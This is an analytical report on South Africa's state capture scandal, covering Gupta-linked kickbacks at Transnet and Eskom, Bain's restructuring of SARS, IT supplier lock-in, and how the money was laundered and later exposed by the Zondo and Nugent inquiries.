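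Alister Chabi, an actuary who gave expert evidence, was more generous to the company. Corruption Watch's *Zondo Commission* (2019) reports that he thought an 11 per cent increase would have been enough. On that basis, the locomotives should have cost about R42.8 billion, which left nearly R12 billion of the new estimate unexplained. HeraldLIVE's *Zondo report* (2022) says the Commission concluded that Transnet had agreed to the higher price "without any reasonable justification".

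Someone at Transnet should have caught this. But the proposal reached the full board through Molefe, Singh and Sharma's committee, so the directors had to rely on people with a reason to defend the increase.

### Who received the extra money

Transnet paid the two Chinese manufacturers about R26.3 billion for locomotives. The Commission's investigators documented R3.40 billion in kickbacks from those manufacturers and suspected another R3.77 billion. The documented kickbacks were about 13 per cent of what the manufacturers received (3.40 ÷ 26.3). If the suspected payments were also kickbacks, the total is R7.17 billion, or about 27 per cent. The lower figure is safer to quote, but it is a minimum because it excludes any payments the investigators did not find or could not explain.

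Smaller sums were paid in other ways. HeraldLIVE reports that China North Rail paid R76.6 million to Business Expansion Structured Products (BEX), and that the Commission wanted the directors of both companies investigated for corruption and racketeering. Nicolson, in *State Capture Central*, adds that three former drivers for Transnet executives testified behind closed doors about cash bribes. Their testimony was crucial to the allegation that the Guptas had paid the executives personally. Cash is harder to trace than a bank transfer, so this part of the case depends more on the witnesses' credibility.

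An inflated price from China South Rail would have stood out beside a fair one from Bombardier, which was building electric locomotives under the same tender, so the rival bidders' prices went up as well. Bombardier and General Electric were supplying 473 of the 1,064 locomotives, or 44 per cent of the order. Transnet paid extra on that large part of the purchase even though the extra money did not have to reach the Gupta enterprise. The scheme therefore cost Transnet more than the kickbacks, and anyone who later compared the four contracts to find the fair price would have been comparing inflated figures with each other.

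### Advisers who passed on their fees

The enterprise also made money from the advice that Transnet bought. In December 2012 Essa arranged a meeting between Singh and Niven Pillay of Regiments Capital, a financial advisory firm in Johannesburg. Days later Regiments became McKinsey's local partner on the locomotive purchase. Several witnesses told the Commission that there had been no open tender, according to Corruption Watch. Regiments paid between 50 and 95 per cent of its fees to companies belonging to Essa and another businessman, Kuben Moodley, under agreements with those companies.

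Trillian, an offshoot of Regiments, took over Regiments' Transnet contract in 2016. By then, Gama had authorised a R93 million payment to Trillian for negotiating a R12 billion loan that helped pay for the locomotives. The Commission found no evidence that Trillian had worked on the loan. About R74 million, or 80 per cent of the fee, went to Moodley's company Albatime, which the Commission counted as part of the Gupta enterprise.

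These shares are far higher than the 13 to 27 per cent on the locomotives, probably because a manufacturer has to pay for steel and labour out of what it receives. An adviser who does little work has few costs and can pass on nearly everything. The locomotives still brought in much more money, since even 13 per cent of R26.3 billion is about 46 times what Albatime received from the loan fee. The advisers were also useful because their contracts gave them considerable influence over what Transnet bought and how it paid.

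### Buying a coal mine with Eskom's help

At Eskom the enterprise used public money to buy a supplier. Optimum, a coal mine owned by the Swiss commodities company Glencore, was selling coal to Eskom at a loss under an old contract. Eskom refused to raise the price and demanded about R2 billion in penalties for poor-quality coal. In 2015 the mine went into business rescue, a South African procedure for companies that cannot pay their debts. Tegeta Exploration and Resources, a Gupta company in which Duduzane Zuma had an interest, then agreed to buy it.

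Mosebenzi Zwane helped with the negotiations. He had been the Free State's agriculture minister when Estina got the dairy project, and President Zuma appointed him national minister of mineral resources in September 2015. That December he was in Switzerland with Essa and Rajesh Gupta for talks with Glencore. A minister's legitimate interest in saving a mine and its jobs does not explain why he would negotiate alongside one particular buyer.

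Eskom supported Tegeta with a R1.68 billion guarantee and a R659 million payment, which it described as an advance for coal. The two amounts should not be added together, because a guarantee costs nothing unless someone calls on it. The Mail & Guardian's *R57-billion* (2022) reports the Commission's finding that Molefe, Singh and Matshela Koko knew Eskom's money was helping to fund the takeover. The Commission also found that at least R1.7 billion of the roughly R2 billion purchase price came from criminal sources.

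Tegeta could now sell Optimum's coal to Eskom, the customer that had helped pay for the mine. The Commission also found irregularities in a coal supply contract with Tegeta worth more than R3.7 billion, according to Africanews (2022). Duduzane Zuma was the second-largest beneficiary of the Optimum purchase, with R342 million. This is strong evidence that the president's family profited, and it fits the view that the Zumas were partners in the network, but it does not show how much the president knew about the financing.

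### The Commission's three totals

The Commission's final report in 2022 put three figures on the Gupta enterprise's dealings with the state. People often confuse them.

| Figure | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tainted spending | All public money paid under contracts in which the Commission found the Gupta enterprise involved | About R57.3 billion |
| Money received | The part that reached the Gupta enterprise | At least R15.5 billion |
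| Kickbacks | Suppliers' secret payments in return for contracts | R8.1 billion |

The figures overlap, so adding them would count some of the money more than once. Tainted spending, about $3.8 billion at the exchange rate of early 2022, includes the full price of locomotives that Transnet received. The R15.5 billion received is about 27 per cent of that spending. Even this smaller sum is not a simple measure of theft, because it includes payments to Gupta companies that supplied something. Eskom burned coal from Tegeta, for instance, although it may have paid too much.

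Transnet accounts for about R41.2 billion of the tainted spending, or 72 per cent. Transnet and Eskom, which both had very large budgets for equipment and fuel, together account for more than 97 per cent. All other public bodies, including the Free State government, account for less than R1.8 billion combined. The dairy was therefore a small part of the total, though it mattered a great deal to the farmers of Vrede.

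Newspapers have often treated the first figure as if it were the second. The Mail & Guardian wrote that more than 97 per cent of the R57 billion had been "syphoned" from Transnet and Eskom, which is almost four times what the Guptas demonstrably received. The Conversation's *State capture in South Africa* likewise describes the R41 billion at Transnet as losses. TechCentral had earlier made the same mistake with a preliminary total of R49.1 billion, which it said the state had put into "criminal enterprises". That total came from Paul Holden, who traced the money for the Commission.

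Holden's earlier total was about R8 billion lower than the final figure, which shows that these figures include only what investigators had traced at the time. All three cover the Gupta enterprise alone, so they leave out most of what other networks, such as the one around Bosasa, took from the state.

### What the state lost

None of the three totals measures the state's loss. Calculating that would require knowing what Transnet and Eskom would have bought, and at what price, without the Gupta enterprise's involvement. The Commission described several kinds of loss but could put a figure only on the kickbacks, because these are payments between accounts that investigators can add up from bank records.

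The Commission had no comparable record of contractors' excess profits, because an invoice shows what a supplier charged but not what it would have charged a more careful customer. The Commission believed that the enterprise had created a culture of indifference to cost at many state companies, and that suppliers the enterprise protected had exploited this by charging more than they needed to recover the kickbacks they paid.

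Transnet and Eskom also paid for things they did not need. Nicolson quotes the Commission's complaint that Transnet paid substantial fees to consultants "for work that should have been done internally". Some of that work may have had value, so the loss may be less than the whole fee, and calculating it would require judging each assignment separately. The companies suffered further damage later, as they lost capable staff and ran short of money. This damage is harder to measure because the effects of capture are difficult to separate from those of ordinary bad management.

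The locomotive purchase suggests how much the R8.1 billion might leave out. Chabi's evidence implies that Transnet's estimate for the 1,064 locomotives was almost R12 billion too high, which is more than the kickbacks the Commission counted across all contracts. But the estimate was only a planned cost. Engineering News' *Inquiry hears Transnet paid R42.5bn for new locomotives* reports that Transnet had paid R42.5 billion to all four manufacturers for all three purchases by mid-2019. The excess it had actually paid by then was therefore probably less than R12 billion, though it could still have been well above the kickbacks.

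### The cost to the whole economy

Published estimates of the wider economic cost are much higher. The best known is R1.5 trillion for Zuma's second term, from Daily Maverick's *State Capture wipes out third of SA’s R4.9-trillion GDP* (2019). The title compares a cost built up over almost four years with one year's output. Spread over the term, R1.5 trillion would still be about 8 per cent of GDP a year.

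Estimates of this size combine direct theft with lost tax revenue and lost investment, as Engineering News' *The real cost of graft in South Africa* (2019) explains. Including the indirect losses is reasonable, since damage to the revenue service or to investors' confidence can easily cost more than the thefts themselves. But lower investment reduces growth, which reduces tax revenue, so an estimate that adds all three losses may count part of the damage twice.

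The total's meaning has also changed as people repeated it. The Citizen's *R1.5 trillion looted in corruption* wrongly presented it as stolen money and calculated that it could have bought every South African a hamburger a day for two years. R1.5 trillion is 26 times all the tainted spending the Commission found.

Financial Mail's *Counting the cost of state capture* (2018) used a simpler method that anyone can check, comparing actual GDP with the Treasury's 2015 forecast. GDP fell short by R21 billion in 2015, R56 billion in 2016 and R52 billion in 2017, almost R130 billion in total. The economist Isaah Mhlanga argued that the cost of state capture should include this shortfall, because South Africa usually follows the world economy closely but had missed an upswing that reached the rest of sub-Saharan Africa.

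This method attributes the whole forecasting error to capture. South Africa also had a severe drought in those years, and low commodity prices hurt other African exporters too, so growth across sub-Saharan Africa was very weak in 2016. But the method could also miss some of the damage, because a forecast from 2015 already reflected several years of capture at Transnet. The comparison also stops in 2017, before the full effects on the railways and the electricity supply had appeared.

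Other figures are harder to assess. Ramaphosa has said that state capture could easily have cost more than R500 billion, and that others had suggested R1 trillion, according to Engineering News' *Ramaphosa says State capture cost SA more than R500bn*. These are round numbers, and as Zuma's successor he had some political interest in a large one. Daily Investor cites an estimate, which it attributes to the South African Reserve Bank, that capture reduced growth by roughly 4 per cent a year. If that means four percentage points, it is very hard to believe. Growth in 2017 was 1.3 per cent, so without capture it would have been above 5 per cent, when the Treasury had hoped for only 3.

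BusinessTech's *South Africa kisses R4.5 trillion goodbye* reports a still larger sum from the investment company Investec, which compared South Africa's growth with that of other emerging markets. But that sum is the cost of slow growth in general, which only partly coincided with state capture. Investec attributed the slow growth partly to crime, power cuts, decaying infrastructure and foreign policy.

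South Africa's investment fell from just under 19 per cent of GDP in 2013 to about 15 per cent in 2019, while official unemployment rose from 24.7 to 28.7 per cent, according to the economist Kenneth Creamer. He attributes some of the decline to structural causes. Capture very probably contributed, since it weakened the companies that supplied most of the country's electricity and carried its freight. The total damage may well be many times the R15.5 billion that reached the Guptas, but no published estimate convincingly separates the effect of capture from the other causes.

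## Consultants and IT suppliers as a way into the state

The advisers on Transnet's locomotive purchase were useful to the Gupta enterprise mainly because they passed on their fees. A supplier can also give a network some control over the agency itself. Consultants may redesign an agency and so decide which units survive, and an IT supplier may end up running systems the agency cannot work without. The management consultancy Bain redesigned the revenue service, SARS. T-Systems, the IT services arm of the German company Deutsche Telekom, ran systems for Transnet and Eskom.

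### SARS before Bain

In 2018 the retired judge Robert Nugent led an inquiry into the South African Revenue Service (SARS), separate from the Zondo Commission, and heard 64 witnesses. His report, *Commission of Inquiry into Tax Administration and Governance by SARS* (Nugent, 2018), describes an agency that other countries came to learn from. In 2014 the International Monetary Fund compared SARS with good international practice on 27 indicators. SARS met the standard on 15 and fell one grade short on 11 of the other 12. Its Large Business Centre, which handled all the tax affairs of big companies in one place, brought in about 30 per cent of revenue.

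Bain and Tom Moyane, who later became commissioner of SARS, had planned to restructure it before either of them had worked there. A new commissioner could still have had good reasons to order a review. Some employees told the inquiry, mostly anonymously, that SARS managers were dictatorial and that too few people held too much power. Ivan Pillay, the acting commissioner before Moyane, was already planning changes to the way SARS worked.

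### A paid introduction to the president

Vittorio Massone, the head of Bain's South African office, first met Jacob Zuma in August 2012. Sipho Maseko, whom Transnet's board had wanted as chief executive in 2009, arranged the meeting. Massone said it was about "Phoenix", a project to win Bain work across South Africa's public institutions.

In November 2013 Bain signed a contract with Ambrobrite, a company owned by the television producer Duma Ndlovu and another artist, Mandla KaNozulu. The contract cited Ambrobrite's "intelligence" that several state bodies would soon have new leaders, and shortlisted SARS, the Post Office and Eskom as targets. Athol Williams, whom Bain later hired to oversee its internal investigation, told the Commission that Ambrobrite had no trading history and had never filed financial statements. Bain paid Ambrobrite R3.6 million a year, more than it paid all but one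 of its 53 outside advisers worldwide. Williams concluded that Bain was paying for access to politicians.

Senior people at Bain objected to the contract. Massone replied that Ambrobrite would only tell Bain about changes in key positions at a few selected companies. Even that was a concern, because a consultancy that knows who will run a public body before the public does can win over the new leader while its competitors are still dealing with the old one.

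The Commission counted about 17 meetings between Massone and Zuma from August 2012 to July 2014. Bain puts the number at about a dozen. Massone's proposals went well beyond SARS and included a single agency to handle all government procurement. Massone told a colleague after one meeting with Zuma, "He loves it". Such an agency could have saved money through bulk buying, but it would also have given whoever controlled it a say in every large public contract.

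### Planning for a job that was still open

The finance ministry advertised the post of SARS commissioner in 2013 and received more than 120 applications. Pravin Gordhan, then finance minister, suggested that Zuma put his preferred candidate through the usual interviews, but Zuma appears to have ignored him. Moyane, a former head of the prison service, first swore that Zuma had promised him the job before the ministry advertised it. He later told the Commission that this was a mistake and that the conversation took place after he applied.

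Massone met Moyane in October 2013, almost a year before Moyane was appointed. Bain had already prepared 26 slides, based entirely on public sources, calling for a "profound strategy refresh" at SARS. On 4 April 2014, the day after a meeting with Zuma, Massone wrote to his colleague Fabrice Franzen: "Sars is aa go, right after the elections". Nugent inferred that Zuma had assured Massone that Moyane would get the job and Bain would get the work, although Massone had sworn that nobody discussed SARS at his meetings with Zuma.

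In June Bain presented Moyane with a plan for his first 100 days. It proposed "testing" Barry Hore, the chief operating officer, and one slide included the instruction to "identify individuals to neutralize". Bain's general counsel later offered a harmless reading of the phrase, and Moyane told the Commission that he had never meant to neutralise anyone. Later in June Bain showed him a possible new organisation chart, much of which reappeared in Bain's eventual recommendations.

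By late August Jonas Makwakwa, a SARS employee, was attending the meetings too. The Commission concluded that he had given Bain confidential information from inside the agency.

Zuma appointed Moyane in September 2014, and Hore resigned about two months later. Massone wrote to Franzen, "Now I'm scared by Tom", adding that Hore was supposed to have been untouchable. Massone later told the inquiry that Bain had not understood whom it was dealing with, which is hard to reconcile with that email.

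### How Bain won the contract

In November 2014 Moyane asked the finance minister, Nhlanhla Nene, for permission to approach several consultancies about a review. He did not mention that he had been planning one with Bain. Nene approved the process. SARS first tried to use an existing contract between Bain and Telkom, the partly state-owned telephone company that Maseko now ran. Massone wrote to Maseko that this would avoid "long and complicated tender processes".

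When the Telkom plan failed, SARS turned to confinement and invited only five firms to bid. It issued the request on 11 December, and Bain had priced its offer by the next day. A Treasury official, Solomon Tshitangano, told the inquiry that this speed made him suspect Bain had seen the request in advance. It later emerged that Franzen had written a draft of it.

Bain offered to do the first phase for R2.38 million, half its normal rates and slightly less than the next-lowest bid. The SARS committee that approved the award had been told that any later work would be opened to competing bids. Instead, SARS gave Bain the second phase without competition, at close to its full rates. The fee was about R164 million, almost 70 times the discount Bain had given on the first phase. Treasury rules allowed an award without competition only in an emergency or when there was a single possible supplier,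 and neither condition applied.

SARS's finance chief told Nugent that a cheap first bid of this kind was not unusual. The practice need not be corrupt, since a private customer who is happy with the first job may well hire the same firm again. But in public procurement it lets a supplier compete for a small part of the work and then get the rest at prices that have not been tested by competition.

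In 2016 Bain argued for another extension because its first two phases would be wasted without a third. Williams told the Commission that the third phase was about something else, but the Treasury did not want to be responsible for wasted spending. By the Commission's count, Bain's work at SARS eventually lasted 27 months and cost R167 million.

### Taking the agency apart

Bain's review took about six weeks. Moyane told the consultants whom they could interview, and managers testified that Bain had consulted them briefly or not at all. Nobody from Bain spoke to Rae Vivier, the head of customs. Bain then offered four structures, and Moyane insisted on changes that produced a fifth. The fifth put the tax affairs of individuals and companies into a single division, which Makwakwa later ran.

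Two outside checks did little to stop this. SARS's advisory board approved the structure after a presentation of about an hour, although its chairman, Judge Kroon, admitted he had not known how SARS was organised before. Nene had approved only the hiring of consultants.

Bain had considerable influence over the new structure, but it was probably not the captor. Moyane had the president's backing, controlled Bain's access to staff and overruled its proposals. Nugent thought Moyane wanted control of SARS and Bain wanted money. The consultants gave Moyane a plan, and their international reputation made a change he already wanted look independently recommended.

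The restructuring displaced about 200 managers, some of whom ended up in posts without duties or a job description. Pillay and four other senior figures left between February and May 2015, including Johann van Loggerenberg, who had run several investigation units. They had been under attack since 2014, when the *Sunday Times* began publishing claims that SARS had run an illegal "rogue unit" that spied on Zuma. Moyane used the claims to suspend SARS's executive committee. The newspaper later withdrew them, and in 2020 the High Court found no basis for the claim that the unit was unlawful. The Commission did not believe Moyane's statement that he had played no part in the departures.

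The new structure also divided work that teams had handled from start to finish. The Large Business Centre's lawyers moved to the legal division and its auditors to the audit division, so no one had a full picture of a company's affairs. Dion Nannoolal, who worked in debt enforcement, testified that an order to freeze the assets of a group of companies had needed four to six signatures before the change and needed eight to 12 after it, which gave a tax evader more time to move money. Massone blamed a lack of cooperation between the new divisions.

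Units that investigated organised crime and politically sensitive cases disappeared. SARS also split up its internal anti-corruption unit, which a government review had ranked best among 85 departments. The *Final report of the Nugent Inquiry into Tax Administration and Governance* (2018) recounts that the anti-corruption unit's investigators were left to pursue forged medical notes and false mileage claims. A new "Tobacco Task Team", which reported to Moyane, investigated the officials who had been investigating cigarette smuggling. Two of those officials were suspended on charges that turned out to be trumped up.

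### The end of IT modernisation

SARS had spent about a decade replacing its paper forms with its own computer systems, which also contained automatic checks on how officials handled a taxpayer's case. In September 2014 its executives approved 25 more projects. Moyane stopped the programme soon after he arrived, without discussing it with Hore, who had led it. After that, SARS made only small repairs and adjustments to its systems.

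Bain's plan had also recommended a review of SARS's IT, which led to contracts for Gartner, an American IT consultancy. BusinessLIVE's *‘Destructive’ Bain and Gartner under fire in final Sars inquiry report* (2018) puts the two firms' irregular contracts at about R400 million together, so Gartner's were worth more than Bain's. Nugent considered the resulting work largely pointless. He also thought that SARS could not have kept up its earlier pace indefinitely, because so much had depended on Hore. The programme was due to finish its main work in 2015 anyway, but SARS lost the continuous upgrading that Hore had recommended in his handover notes, as well as the people who could have done it.

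### How much revenue was lost

Tax revenue fell short of the government's forecast in each of the four years the inquiry examined. The gap was R7.3 billion in 2014/15, R11.3 billion in 2015/16, R30.7 billion in 2016/17 and about R49 billion in 2017/18. The four gaps total about R98 billion, which matches the "R100bn hole" in BusinessLIVE's *Sars commissioner should be apolitical, says Nugent* (2018).

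Moyane does not deserve blame for the whole amount, because forecasts depend on expected growth and the economy was weak in those years. But the total could also understate the damage, because forecasters who see collections fall one year will expect less the next. Moyane pointed out that SARS first collected more than R1 trillion under his leadership, but this is weak evidence of his performance because inflation alone would eventually have taken revenue past that mark.

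The pattern of shortfalls is better evidence than the total. Cecil Morden, a former Treasury official who analysed the figures for the inquiry, found that customs and excise duties had the largest shortfalls relative to their size. Collecting these taxes depends heavily on inspections and action against smuggling, although a weak economy also lowers revenue by reducing imports. The Nugent Commission noted that tobacco revenue declined at the same time as the units that investigated illegal trade were broken up.

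Van Loggerenberg told the Commission that tobacco excise had risen from R10.8 billion in 2011/12 to R13.1 billion during Project Honey Badger, an investigation into the cigarette trade. After SARS halted the project, he said, excise fell by 15 per cent and illegal cigarettes grew to 30 per cent of the market. As the former head of the investigators, he had an interest in showing that they were effective. People may also have been smoking less, but that would not explain why a larger share of cigarettes was illegal. SARS very probably lost billions of rand through weaker enforcement, though nobody has convincingly separated that loss from the effects of slow growth.

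### Bain's account

In its response to the inquiry's report, Bain & Company (2018) called its work at SARS a "serious failure". It also conceded that Massone had known about Moyane's appointment in advance and that the contract was "irregular", according to BusinessLIVE's *Bain admits to ‘serious failure’ with Sars* (2018). By then, Bain had repaid almost R217 million in fees and interest.

Bain & Company denies that it broke the law or set out to damage SARS. It blames Massone's poor judgement and its own weak supervision of him, and accepts that it should have withdrawn once Moyane's different aims became clear. It says SARS, as the customer, was responsible for following procurement rules and, as far as Bain knows, never used Franzen's draft. It also says it had no dealings with the Guptas and turned down a partnership with Trillian, the Gupta-linked advisory firm, in 2016.

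Some of this is convincing. Nugent thought Bain wanted money, which supports the firm's claim that it did not intend to weaken tax collection. There is no evidence that the Guptas were behind Bain's contract, so its fees are not part of the spending the Commission counted as tainted. The SARS case therefore supports the view that Zuma's networks extended beyond the Guptas.

Bain is less convincing on the tender. A firm that helps the future customer plan the work and then drafts the request for bids has an advantage over its rivals, even if the customer rewrites the draft. Bain relies on a review by the law firm Baker McKenzie that found no evidence of illegal conduct. The review covered the right subjects, including Ambrobrite and the meetings with Zuma. But Baker McKenzie (2022) describes it as a "privileged" investigation commissioned by Bain, so its full contents are legally protected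 from disclosure.

Outsiders have had little chance to test Bain's version. Massone returned to Italy, citing illness, before Nugent could question him again. Nugent accused him of perjury, but Massone maintained he had said all he could remember. At the Commission, Bain applied to cross-examine Williams but withdrew the application when Zondo said Bain would first have to give its own full account.

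The Commission concluded that Zuma, Moyane and Bain had worked together to capture SARS. It recommended that the state re-examine all its contracts with Bain and that investigators determine whether the SARS work warranted charges, according to Engineering News' *Graft probe makes damning findings against top officials*. It also recommended charging Moyane with perjury for allegedly giving false evidence to Parliament. He has denied wrongdoing.

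### T-Systems and the cost of leaving

Bain had to persuade SARS that it needed restructuring, but Transnet and Eskom could not do without IT services. This exposed them to lock-in, where changing supplier is so expensive or risky that the customer stays even on bad terms. A railway that moves its computer systems to a new company has to copy years of data and retrain staff while keeping the trains running. Even honest managers may overpay their existing supplier rather than risk a failure.

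Transnet became more dependent on outside suppliers in 2007, when it disposed of its own data centre and network provider because it did not regard either as core business. The Mail & Guardian reports that it hired T-Systems. Many companies outsource IT for the same reason, but Transnet could no longer easily take the work back. A customer without its own specialists also finds it harder to judge whether a supplier's price is fair.

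Transnet paid T-Systems an average of about R263 million a year at first, and about R803 million a year after it extended the contract. At Eskom, a T-Systems contract grew from R2.9 billion to R7.8 billion through five renewals, while Eskom repeatedly invited new bids and then cancelled the tenders. Inflation or additional services may account for part of these increases, and the Eskom total also covers more years. But Eskom added the extra R4.9 billion without completing a competitive tender.

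A cancelled tender helps the existing supplier, because the customer still needs the service and extends the current contract while it prepares a new tender. Each extension looks reasonable when the only alternative is to switch off the computers. Someone reading only the contract files would have struggled to tell corruption from poor planning.

The evidence of corruption at Transnet comes from a contract where lock-in should have worked against T-Systems. In 2013 Transnet was choosing a company to run its telecommunications network, which Neotel already operated. TechCentral reports that Neotel's bid scored highest of the three shortlisted and T-Systems' scored lowest. Neotel won the contract while Brian Molefe, Transnet's chief executive, was on leave. On 20 November Molefe reversed the decision and chose T-Systems, together with the state company Broadband Infraco.

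Salim Essa, the Guptas' associate, had connections to both winners. Malusi Gigaba, the minister of public enterprises, had appointed him to Broadband Infraco's board. Essa's wife owned Zestilor, a company with links to T-Systems. Corruption Watch reports that in 2015 T-Systems transferred part of its rights under its Transnet contract to Zestilor. The new holder of a contractual right can collect the payments that go with it, so Essa's family could profit from Transnet's dependence on its IT supplier.

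### Neotel pays as well

Neotel was still running the network after Molefe's decision, because any handover would take time. It signed a new contract with Transnet in December 2014. In 2014 and 2015 it also made at least two suspicious payments, totalling R75.6 million, to a company called Homix. One related to Transnet's purchase of Cisco switches and routers.

Journalists could not trace the directors of Homix, a letterbox company. The Mail & Guardian reports that the Commission treated Homix as a channel for money to the Gupta enterprise and found that Neotel's contracts had a motive "other than a business rationale". Neotel's auditor had already flagged the payments. ITWeb reports that the Commission recommended criminal investigations of several IT firms at Transnet, including Neotel and T-Systems, which allegedly played pivotal roles.

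Neotel may have paid because it had learned that the best bid was not enough to win. This would not excuse the payments, but it would explain how a corrupt network can profit from whichever supplier wins. The network only needs bidders to believe that it can change the result, because a company that refuses to pay then risks losing to a worse competitor.

### SAP's commissions and McKinsey's partners

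The German software company SAP paid for access through sales commissions. In 2018 it acknowledged paying intermediaries about R129 million on contracts with Transnet and Eskom worth about R660 million, or almost 20 per cent of the contracts' value. Software companies often pay commissions to firms that find them customers or install their products, but Transnet and Eskom already used SAP's software, so SAP had little need for an introduction.

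McKinsey worked with local partners, such as Regiments at Transnet. South African policy encourages large foreign suppliers to share public contracts with black-owned firms, which apartheid had shut out of such work. The policy has a good purpose, but it also lets a network profit from a foreign company's contract by controlling the choice of local partner.

Eskom hired McKinsey in 2015 to help it save money, with fees that depended on the savings. It paid McKinsey about R1 billion and Trillian nearly R600 million, though Trillian had no contract of its own with Eskom. McKinsey's consultants may have done real work for their fee, but what Eskom received from Trillian is much less clear. McKinsey returned about R1 billion to Eskom in 2018 and later agreed to repay fees from Transnet and South African Airways. McKinsey and SAP have since settled foreign bribery cases with American authorities.

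### A third of tainted spending

IT and telecoms companies received about R19.1 billion, or one third, of the R57.3 billion in tainted spending linked to the Gupta enterprise, according to a rough estimate from the Commission's table of payments. Only the locomotives accounted for more.

The one-third share is easy to misread because tainted spending covers whole contracts, including payments from years before any wrongdoing. T-Systems, for example, was working for Transnet before Zuma became president. Much of the R19.1 billion also paid for data centres and networks that the state companies used.

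The suppliers gained contracts that they might have lost in open competition, and the Gupta enterprise gained a share of the income from services that state companies had to keep buying. At SARS, money was a smaller part of the benefit to Zuma's allies. Van Loggerenberg told the Commission that nearly all the halted investigations he described involved people with political connections. If he was right, breaking up his units protected those people from tax bills and possibly from prosecution. That protection may have been worth far more to them than a share of Bain's fees.

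SARS got back more money from Bain than it had paid, but repayment could not restore the skills it had lost. In his final report, Nugent recommended that SARS re-establish the Large Business Centre and the unit that had measured taxpayer compliance. By then, many of the people who knew how to run them had left or had spent years in posts with nothing to do.

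## How the capture stayed hidden and how it was exposed

Most of the payments in the South African case left a record. Transnet, Eskom and SARS had contracts, invoices and minutes that auditors could read. These records showed whom the institutions had paid, but not the real reason for a payment or who ended up with the money. The Gupta enterprise hid both with misleading documents, a succession of front companies and foreign bank accounts. It also tried to influence public opinion.

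### Documents that looked normal

Advice is easy to invoice for falsely because nobody can count it afterwards. A depot manager can check that 95 locomotives have arrived, but a finance clerk can't check hours of negotiation in the same way. Trillian's R93 million fee for a loan it had not worked on looked like any other adviser's fee. Corruption Watch reports that a meeting in Dubai took place between that payment and Siyabonga Gama's formal promotion to chief executive of Transnet, which nobody could have learned from the invoice.

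Consultancy agreements disguised kickbacks in a similar way. They presented the companies that received money from the Chinese locomotive manufacturers as agents who had earned a commission by helping to win the business. Legitimate exporters also use agents, so such an agreement is not suspicious in itself. It can be suspicious if the agent signed it after the customer had chosen a supplier, when the agent could no longer help win the business. Some of the agreements were backdated, which removed that warning sign.

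### Fifteen front companies and two foreign cities

Money laundering means disguising where criminal money came from so that its owner can spend it openly. Paul Holden, who traced the money for the Commission, used the term "first-level laundry vehicles" for the companies that took the first payment from a state contractor such as Regiments. In Daily Maverick, he counted 15 of them, which the Gupta enterprise used roughly one after another in four systems.

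The enterprise used Homix, the letterbox company that Neotel paid, for about a year, and Homix received more than R395 million. In May 2015 Homix made payments directly to a company in Hong Kong. The Reserve Bank, which polices transfers out of the country, noticed these payments, and the enterprise switched to other companies.

Replacing the front companies limited the damage from any one discovery. A company that stops trading after a year may never produce audited accounts, and by the time an investigator identifies it, its bank account will probably be empty. Someone who could see all 15 companies together would have noticed the same few contractors paying a series of businesses with no obvious staff. But in 2015 no bank or auditor could see this pattern, because each knew only its own clients.

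In *Guptas wove an intricate global web of money laundering, commission hears*, Kretzmann (2020) reports three techniques that Holden found in the enterprise's internal ledgers. In "round-tripping", money leaves a company and comes back from elsewhere disguised as a loan, a sale or a new investment. "Smurfing" splits a large sum into payments too small to attract attention. A "cash firebreak" interrupts the electronic trail by turning the money into banknotes before it moves on.

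The R280 million that the Free State paid to Estina circulated through South African and offshore Gupta companies. The part that paid for the family wedding in 2013 went to Dubai and came back to Linkway Trading, a Gupta company in South Africa, as if a foreign customer had hired Linkway to organise an event. KPMG, Linkway's auditor, accepted the wedding as a business expense. It later admitted that its work fell well short of its own standards.

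The State Capture Commission's *The Public Funds Diverted to the Gupta Enterprise through State Capture* covers both local and international laundering networks. The foreign networks made the locomotive kickbacks, one of the enterprise's largest sources of income, almost invisible from South Africa. The manufacturers paid the kickbacks to companies in Dubai and, later, to Salim Essa's companies in Hong Kong. A South African bank could see Transnet paying a real manufacturer for locomotives, but not the kickback, which moved between two foreign accounts.

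The family moved so much money around that it needed careful ledgers to track which company held what. Those ledgers later helped Holden reconstruct the scheme.

### A newspaper and a public relations campaign

The Guptas launched *The New Age* in December 2010 and a television channel, ANN7, in 2013. Corruption Watch estimates that TNA Media, the newspaper's publisher, benefited from more than R254 million in public money. State companies bought advertising and subscriptions, and sponsored business breakfasts that the public broadcaster showed live. Some of this may have been worth the money, but *The New Age* never submitted its sales figures to the industry's independent auditor, so its advertisers could not check how many readers they were reaching.

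Themba Maseko (not the Sipho Maseko of the Transnet story) was the government's chief spokesman until early 2011. He said that Ajay Gupta had demanded the government's whole advertising budget, about R600 million a year, for the newspaper, and that Zuma had phoned him beforehand to ask him to help the family. Maseko refused, and lost his post within months. Zuma said he did not remember the call.

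In early 2016 the Guptas' holding company, Oakbay, hired the London public relations firm Bell Pottinger for about £100,000 a month. The firm's campaign against "economic apartheid" presented the family's critics as defenders of white wealth. The message was persuasive partly because white South Africans still owned a very large share of the economy. Bell Pottinger dropped Oakbay in April 2017 and apologised that July. Britain's public relations association expelled the firm in September, and it collapsed within days.

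Politicians made similar accusations in private. Ian Sinton, Standard Bank's former head of compliance, testified that ANC leaders had called the bank to party headquarters after it closed the Guptas' accounts. BusinessLIVE's *What the banks said to the state capture commission* (2018) recounts that they asked about a perception that the bank belonged to "white monopoly capital" and oppressed black business, and whether it was taking instructions from Stellenbosch, a wine town where several rich white businessmen live. The South African left had used the phrase "white monopoly capital" for years, so its use here does not show that Bell Pottinger had influenced the ANC leaders.

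The newspaper and the campaign gave people who wanted to support Zuma another way to explain the allegations, but could not stop other newspapers from printing them.

### Suspected for years

The Zondo Commission found that allegations about the Guptas had been before Parliament since 2011, yet no parliamentary committee decided to hold an inquiry until May 2017. In 2016, the ANC majority voted down an opposition motion for one. The 2017 decision came after Brian Molefe, who had left Eskom because of the Public Protector's findings, returned to run the company.

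Some parts of the capture were more covert than others. For several years, outsiders had no particular reason to suspect the locomotive kickbacks. Many politicians and journalists did suspect the Guptas' influence over appointments, but they could not prove it.

Suspicion was easy to deflect while each event had its own explanation. After the Waterkloof landing in 2013, a government inquiry concluded that officials had misused Zuma's name to get permission for the plane. It put most of the blame on Bruce Koloane, the chief of state protocol, whom Zuma later made ambassador to the Netherlands. Testing this account required phone records or a witness, and only a public body could compel either. The bodies best placed to do so answered to Zuma or had lost the people who might have tried, including the chief prosecutor.

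The lack of proof does not excuse Parliament, though. The purpose of an inquiry is to find out what happened, so a committee needs only a serious allegation to call witnesses, not the proof a court needs to convict. Parliament had the power to summon ministers and the executives of state companies throughout those six years.

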